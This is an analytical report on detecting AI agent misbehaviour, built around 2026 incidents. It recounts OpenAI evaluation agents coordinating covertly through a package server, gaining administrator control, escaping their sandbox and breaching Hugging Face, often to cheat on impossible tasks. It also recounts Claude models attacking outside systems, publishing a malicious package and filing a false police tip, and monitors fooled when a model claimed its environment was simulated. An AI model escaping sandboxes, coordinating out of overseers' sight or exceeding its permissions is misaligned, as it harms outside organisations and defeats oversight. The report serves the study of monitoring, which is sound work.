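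Some users suffered much more than others because routing was "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 50 requests each and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong server. If every request were routed independently, about 3,300 conversations would have at least one bad response, and most of those would have only one. With perfectly sticky routing, 80 conversations would have 50 bad responses each. A chart of total bad responses would look the same in both cases, because the total is 4,000 either way.

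Anthropic's evaluations, the standard tests it runs on its models, didn't detect the problem. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The missed detection is unsurprising, because averaging over all requests dilutes the effect of the faulty ones. If a model normally fails 10% of test questions but fails 30% when a request goes to the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate to only 10.16%. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, and about 316,000 questions would be needed for that rise to equal three standard errors. If 16% of requests were affected, the rise would be about 3.4 standard errors on a 1,000-question test, but only if the test questions went through the faulty routing system. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations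 continuously on its production systems.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those not reported as feedback, so the engineers couldn't freely examine the bad responses they needed to reproduce the faults. User reports were also confusing, because each fault caused different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

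A more specific metric, the share of short-context requests sent to servers meant for long contexts, could have revealed the routing fault without anyone reading a conversation. That share should normally be zero, so even 0.8% would stand out. However, someone would have had to anticipate this fault to chart the metric, and it would not have revealed the other two.

Rerunning a prompt helps to locate a fault, but it was unreliable for the compiler error. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result changed with factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

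### The contractor platforms

A monitor can also omit a whole population. AI companies hire people through outside vendors to rate responses and hold test conversations with models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms Anthropic used for this work from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026.

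A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. The raw transcripts survived, but reviewers had no flags to show them which ones to read. A count of flagged exchanges would have been zero for these platforms whether or not anyone had misused them. A control chart wouldn't have helped either, because the classifiers had been off for this traffic since Anthropic first deployed models with the safeguards, leaving no earlier period of normal screening for comparison.

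The remedy is to measure *coverage*, the number of exchanges screened divided by the number served. Coverage on the contractor platforms would have been zero. Operators need to calculate it separately for each platform, since a large company's overall coverage could stay close to 100% with one platform missing. They also need a complete list of platforms from an independent source, such as the servers' request records. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a list drawn up on the same basis would have omitted them.

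Google's product has a similar limitation. It lists only the agents that meet its technical requirements for analysis, and it doesn't analyse a listed agent until the customer enables it. An operator who treats that list as a complete inventory could mistake a missing agent for a healthy one.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything that people had written on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered information that could be used harmlessly or harmfully.

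This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming ones. If staff chose the 30 from the 378, finding no misuse in the 30 is still compatible, at the 95% level, with up to about 34 cases among the 378. This uncertainty matters because the risk report says that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. To estimate how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed, people would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

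In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives programs access to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access path stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company, which contained the problem within 90 minutes.

### Should operators review every transcript?

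The contractor gap is an argument for reviewing everything, because an operator can't know in advance which population will matter. Reading each transcript once after the run may cost much less than the run itself, which would weaken the usual objection that reviewing everything is too expensive. An agent that makes 20 calls normally rereads its growing context at each call. If the context grows evenly, the model processes about ten times the length of the final transcript, so a single review by the same model would process roughly a tenth as much text. Reusing earlier computation makes the agent's rereading cheaper and narrows the gap. Real-time classifiers can be expensive, as Srikumar and Nguyen's figures show, and a check before every action costs more than one review at the end.

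Reviewing each run when it ends takes more resources, but faster detection can justify them. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. In the example pool, a fast review would limit such a fault to a few minutes, but it would come too late to prevent a single irreversible act.

Even with cheaper models, people still have to settle the difficult cases. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that when a monitor flags a bank's agent for its treatment of a new client, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client. That takes knowledge of banking as well as skill in sorting alerts. More automated review can make this harder if it produces more cases than the few qualified people can examine.

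Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because a model can't review text that the operator hasn't recorded. Google's detector requires customers to capture prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. Using a model instead of a person to read the text reduces what staff see, but the operator must still store sensitive transcripts, at least briefly. An operator could restrict the model's output to a category and a severity level, and require approval before anyone opens the transcript. Anthropic's experience in 2025 suggests that such approval should be quick during an investigation, since engineers who can't see bad responses have trouble finding their cause.

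Model reviewers also make mistakes, and adding a second one may not help much. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of serious cases will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same cases. Two copies of one model are more likely to have the same blind spots, as are a reviewer and an agent that share weights.

A reviewer that shares an origin with the work it reviews isn't always lenient. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked an instance of its Mythos 5 model to review a draft of the August risk report, and the model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". One critical review of a document is limited evidence about how well models review thousands of agent transcripts.

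One reply to these objections is the staged checking described earlier, which gives high-stakes deployments the closest scrutiny. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the current practice of choosing what to monitor based on engineering budgets to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. Setting scrutiny by risk is sensible as long as every deployment gets at least a basic check, because a company can leave a population out of its risk assessment, as happened with the contractor platforms.

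Staged checking also misses any serious case that passes the first check, but the operator can estimate how many by sending a random sample of passed transcripts to the second stage. In the example pool, a 1% sample would contain about 16,800 transcripts a week. If the second reviewer found two serious cases in that sample, the first check would be missing roughly 200 a week, though an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain.

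Another reply is to limit what agents can do instead of watching them, for example by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter but argue that these limits protect only against failures someone has predicted. A sandbox can at least make monitoring easier, because an instance that can reach fewer files and websites has fewer ways to misbehave.

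Network logs provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading of a transcript. A gateway that carries all the pool's connections can record each connection's time, destination and amount of data without storing any prompts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* notes that Google runs a separate detector for malicious activity such as connections to known bad addresses. This kind of check can cover every instance at low cost and is unlikely to make the same errors as a language model.

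The gateway can't distinguish a legitimate upload from a stolen file if both go to a permitted website. Tracing a connection to an instance is also difficult when many instances share one network address, or when a new instance takes over the address of one that has just ended. If an address is reassigned every six minutes and two clocks differ by a few minutes, the operator can blame the wrong instance. The operator therefore needs to record which instance used each address and when, or have the gateway attach the instance's identifier to every connection.

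## Incident reports of 2026: which signals fired and which did not

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed in a technical report that August that its staff had seen several warning signs before the intrusion, the earliest in May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is mainly about what the agents did and why. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

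### The OpenAI–Hugging Face timeline

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each instance worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but could download software from a package server that OpenAI ran for many instances. Agents discovered they could leave messages for one another on this server, and later used it to reach the internet.

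The messages began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 12 May, an instance that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it. Other instances found notes like this one and added their own, which turned the server into an improvised message board. The table shows the main signals from then on.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports none |
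| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for reachable network services | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the package server unavailable, and an alert followed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
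| 11–13 July | OpenAI lists no alert during the Hugging Face intrusion | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related calls | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials found in the investigation matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

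The alert on 19 July concerned separate attacks by agents on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. In one run, instances of a different model found access material that earlier instances had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI therefore discovered the intrusion partly because its agents continued to misbehave after it ended.

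Attribution also depended on records from both companies. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. Until the companies compared these findings, each was investigating what looked like a separate incident.

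### Failing to detect and failing to act

Detection worked in May and June. By 27 June responders knew which evaluation had caused the port sweep, and that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. The failure came afterwards, when on-call staff let the run continue, for reasons OpenAI does not give. A port sweep is normal in a test of hacking skill, so staff may have seen many similar alerts that revealed no problem. The message board was harder to dismiss as routine, because the test gave separate instances no reason to communicate.

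The outage a week later was a pool-wide signal. Total load on the server has no ceiling, so heavy use by some of the agents could overwhelm it. But the load did not show what the agents were doing, and they had had administrator control for eight days by the time the server failed.

Responders then found the administrator-level compromise, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though one team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it in June. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

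From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI failed to detect the misbehaviour. It already used models to read its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour (chain-of-thought monitoring), but had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research workloads such as this evaluation. It had also switched off the classifiers that protect its public products, because the test was meant to measure everything the model could do. This gap in coverage resembled the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, except that OpenAI had left the classifiers off deliberately.

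A more sensitive detector could have shortened the second period, but it would have made little difference in June, when the people who received the alert investigated it correctly and then let the run continue.

### A shared credential and a message board

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package server. If the server's log identifies users only by credential, a count of requests per user gives only the total for the whole pool. Investigators then need a separate record, such as the log of network addresses described earlier, to rank instances by activity or find the one that wrote a particular message.

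After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. This closed one route to administrator control but did not give each instance an identity on the server. METR found that agents could write to the later message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, and that the server did not separate different users' activity.

Investigators could partly follow the conversations because agents signed their messages with names they had made up, often based on their tasks, but these names were easy to misread. METR's researchers at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a joint project. They did not learn until their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, and that a later agent had adopted a slightly different version of it.

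The message board let information outlast the instance that found it. On 10 July, one agent discovered working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them, so agents in separate evaluation runs could then use them too. New batches of agents started on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined a board that others had created on 8 July.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that more than 50 had joined the main board within a few hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

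These counts are poor estimates of how often an agent would attack another company when working alone. The 700 agents shared tools, credentials and encouragement, so their decisions were not independent. The same was true of the instances in the earlier example that all read one altered instruction file. An agent rerun alone without the board might behave quite differently.

The tendency to use such a board also outlasted the server. The agents that started the July board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI says that this training rewarded improvised communication in rare cases. Rebuilding the server removed the old route, but every new instance still had whatever habits the model had learned in training.

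By 11 July the problem extended beyond one bad instance in a large pool. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have been 4% of them, enough to show up in a pool-wide average if anyone had measured the right thing. One possible measure is the number of entries on the package server that match no known package. It should be close to zero, but agents sent an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour.

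Random review would probably have worked too. A 1% sample of all runs would have included about 12 of the 1,200 participants. Even when there were only 50 participants, it would have had a 39% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would have had to read runs still in progress, though, because waiting for each run to end could have delayed the review until after the attack.

METR's figures have limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, so they relied on often unreliable AI models to do much of the reading. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, and a small share of the agents' activity was missing from the data. METR also found that agents had altered tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small tests, which is a reason to compare transcripts with records that agents can't access.

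### A steady rate with rising severity

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of agents in a training run that had contributed to the internal research model. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat during training, but that the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply.

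Both can be true. In a hypothetical review, staff check 10,000 runs at each of two points in training and find unauthorised communication in 100 runs each time. Two of the early cases are serious, compared with 20 of the later ones. The table compares three ways to chart this change, measured in Poisson standard deviations.

| Metric | Early review | Later review | Change in standard deviations |
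|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Serious cases only | 2 | 20 | 12.7 |
| Weighted total, with each serious case counted ten times | 118 | 280 | 9.4 |

The total gives no warning, although the other two metrics change sharply. Counting serious cases separately works best here because the mild cases add only noise. A weighted total is more useful when there are several levels of severity and the operator wants a single chart, but its sensitivity depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgement.

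Smaller changes are harder to see. If serious cases rose from two to five, the operator could not conclude much from one review, because a count that averages two will be five or more about 5% of the time by chance. A CUSUM of serious cases over successive reviews would detect such a rise sooner.

Reviewers also have to decide how serious an event is before they know its consequences. OpenAI made its assessment after the intrusion, when the danger of agents sharing data was obvious. In May, a reviewer might have classed a request for a missing file as harmless, or even as sensible teamwork.

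OpenAI's review found that other behaviours did become more frequent. Agents increasingly probed parts of their environment outside their task, and cheating became more common in the training runs that contributed to the incident. Charts of those behaviours could have shown a change without any severity score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a later post, describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour across training steps to spot new problems. If such a system put all unauthorised communication into one category, the chart for that category would still have been nearly flat in this case.

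### The tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI also compared the message board with the evaluation results. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been answered correctly by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

This is probably because many of these tasks were impossible. METR explains that the flaw named in a task sometimes could not be exploited, which the designers of ExploitGym had not intended. Agents given such a task had no legitimate way to pass, and they often began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes them as searching for solutions online. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so a monitor that looked only for stolen answers could have missed much of what they were trying to do.

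Grouping agents by task would have concentrated the signal. Suppose OpenAI ran 30,000 agents spread evenly over the tasks, and 93% of the 1,200 participants had unsolved tasks, matching the share of the discussion about those tasks. About 17% of agents with unsolved tasks would then have joined the board, compared with 0.4% of agents with solved tasks and 4% of the whole pool.

The same grouping makes random review more efficient. A reviewer who can read 1% of all runs could instead read 4.5% of the runs on unsolved tasks. When only 50 agents had joined the board, this change would have raised the chance of finding at least one of them from 39% to about 88%, under the same assumptions.

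Evaluations already measure each task's pass rate. A rate of zero after many attempts suggests which transcripts to read first, though the task may just be hard. It can also help the operator find tasks to repair or remove, and doing so might have prevented much of the misbehaviour in this case.

Difficulty was one factor, but OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the board. Agents with unsolved tasks also tend to work longer, which gives them more time to come across it. An operator could separate these effects by grouping runs by both task and reasoning budget, if the groups were still large enough to compare.

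### Seven runs at Anthropic

Misbehaviour at Anthropic involved far fewer instances. Nine days after OpenAI made the Hugging Face incident public, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's longer assessment, published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

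The four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same target. All seven were security exercises built by one outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Each instance worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between instances and no attempt to hide what they had done. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

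Seven runs are too few for most of the methods that would have worked on OpenAI's 1,200. Reading a random 1% of all runs would have had a 6.8% chance of including at least one of the seven. Reading 10% would have raised that chance to only 52%.

A suitable metric could have found them without anyone reading the runs. In a test that should have no internet access, the normal number of outside connections is zero, so a single connection is enough to raise an alarm. The runs were also long enough for staff to act on an alarm.

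This approach fails when the operator permits internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Counting connections could not have separated those actions from permitted ones, so a monitor would have had to judge what each connection was for.

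In a simulated exercise modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The low number of real incidents therefore reflects how rarely models met this situation more than how they behaved in it. Anthropic is cautious about the simulated figures because the models took harmful actions in the exercise only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

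Reruns also showed that an internal research model was less cautious than the original transcript of its incident suggested. The model had stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, but when Anthropic restarted it from saved points in the transcript, it kept attacking on most of the new runs.

### Searching 141,000 and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It gave the search to AI agents because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR.

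Anthropic's account suggests that the scan missed the incident because the relevant transcripts were never selected for review. If so, reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have found it. It would have been better to start with a complete list of tests from the system that launched them, and check it against network records, than to search for transcripts that looked relevant.

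Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which included many tests unrelated to security, training runs and the logs of subagents. It worked in two stages:

- A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.
- Claude then reviewed those 9.2 million.

The second scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The first stage cut the material for Claude to review by a factor of about 52, but left a severe base-rate problem. Only seven of the 9.2 million transcripts, about one in 1.3 million, belonged to known incidents. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary transcripts would have produced about 9,200 false alarms.

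The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but does not prove that it was sensitive. A scan that detects only 47% of incidents would find four out of four about 5% of the time. Anthropic's staff also knew about these four when they set up the scan. The result applies mainly to misbehaviour that involved the internet, because the first stage would discard a transcript in which an agent damaged internal files with no sign of an outside connection.

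Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. That access would let it check how transcripts were selected, which is where the July scan appears to have gone wrong.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four further kinds of behaviour. Claude models ran commands on an outside server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and got past limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and their real-world effects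 minimal.

One of the forms was a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched a description, although the page described no suspect, and submitted the form. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

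According to the police department, the tip was submitted on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The department's own filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that handles urgent information. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A monitor of denied calls would have recorded nothing. The instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A count of forms submitted to outside websites could have revealed the tip, especially if the operator had expected the tests to submit none.

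The tip also shows how much a severity score depends on who sets it. The scan of 481 million transcripts had reported no further incidents as severe as the first four, and Anthropic's later judgement of the tip is consistent with that result. A false message in a web form ranks low on a scale based on damage to computer systems, but a police force that has to decide which witnesses to believe would rank it higher. An operator that affects outsiders may therefore need a separate count of actions that reach them, including those the company considers minor.

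Anthropic has responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already suspended outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own over the earlier incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Would the new monitors have caught these cases?

Anthropic tested several monitors on its incidents after the event. The table gives the results for the three incidents that it studied in depth.

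| Monitor | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviours "reliably" |
| Security classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Block dangerous security work | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode | Block dangerous autonomous actions | Would have blocked two of three |
| New offline monitors | Read the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught two and missed Mythos 5 |

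The offline monitors missed the most serious incident because the model repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated, which led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. In an experiment by Anthropic, separate instances of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they saw the incident's tool results one at a time, without the earlier context. This suggests a partial remedy, since a reviewer that sees only actions and results may be harder to mislead than one that also reads the agent's explanation.

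Some misbehaviour is visible only over a whole run. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes another OpenAI case in which a model built for very long tasks posted results on a public website after its users had told it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that assesses the entire sequence of actions and can stop the session. An operator could review both individual steps and the whole run, because steps that look harmless one at a time may form a run that does not, and the agent's explanation of the run may make a harmful step look acceptable.

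OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first breach was early on 11 July, so that alert would have come at least nine days before the actual alert on 19 July. The claim is plausible, because hundreds of agents were openly discussing how to cheat and the monitor reads their reasoning. METR did not test the claim, because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned improvements.

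Neither company published a false-alarm rate alongside these results, and a monitor that flagged every run would also have caught every incident. The samples are also very small: a monitor that detects only 37% of such incidents would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The developers already knew what they were looking for, as was the case with the charts that would have flagged Shipman. Anthropic's results are more credible because they include a failure, and other operators can learn a specific weakness of this kind of monitor from it.

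An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they did not. OpenAI's new response rules are therefore at least as important as its new monitor. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity, and the most severe alerts reach someone at any hour. If the teams responsible can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

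Under such a rule, the people who let the June run continue would have needed to show the alert was false, but they had already confirmed it was real. The rule will be hard to sustain if false alarms are frequent, because each one would either halt legitimate research or take half an hour of several teams' time. Staff might then start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly.

A better test would fix a monitor's design and threshold first, then apply the monitor to incidents discovered later. The same monitor would also have to run on several weeks of ordinary transcripts so that the developers could count its false alarms. Anthropic learned of the police tip only on 28 September, so the tip could be used to test any monitor the company had finished by the end of August.
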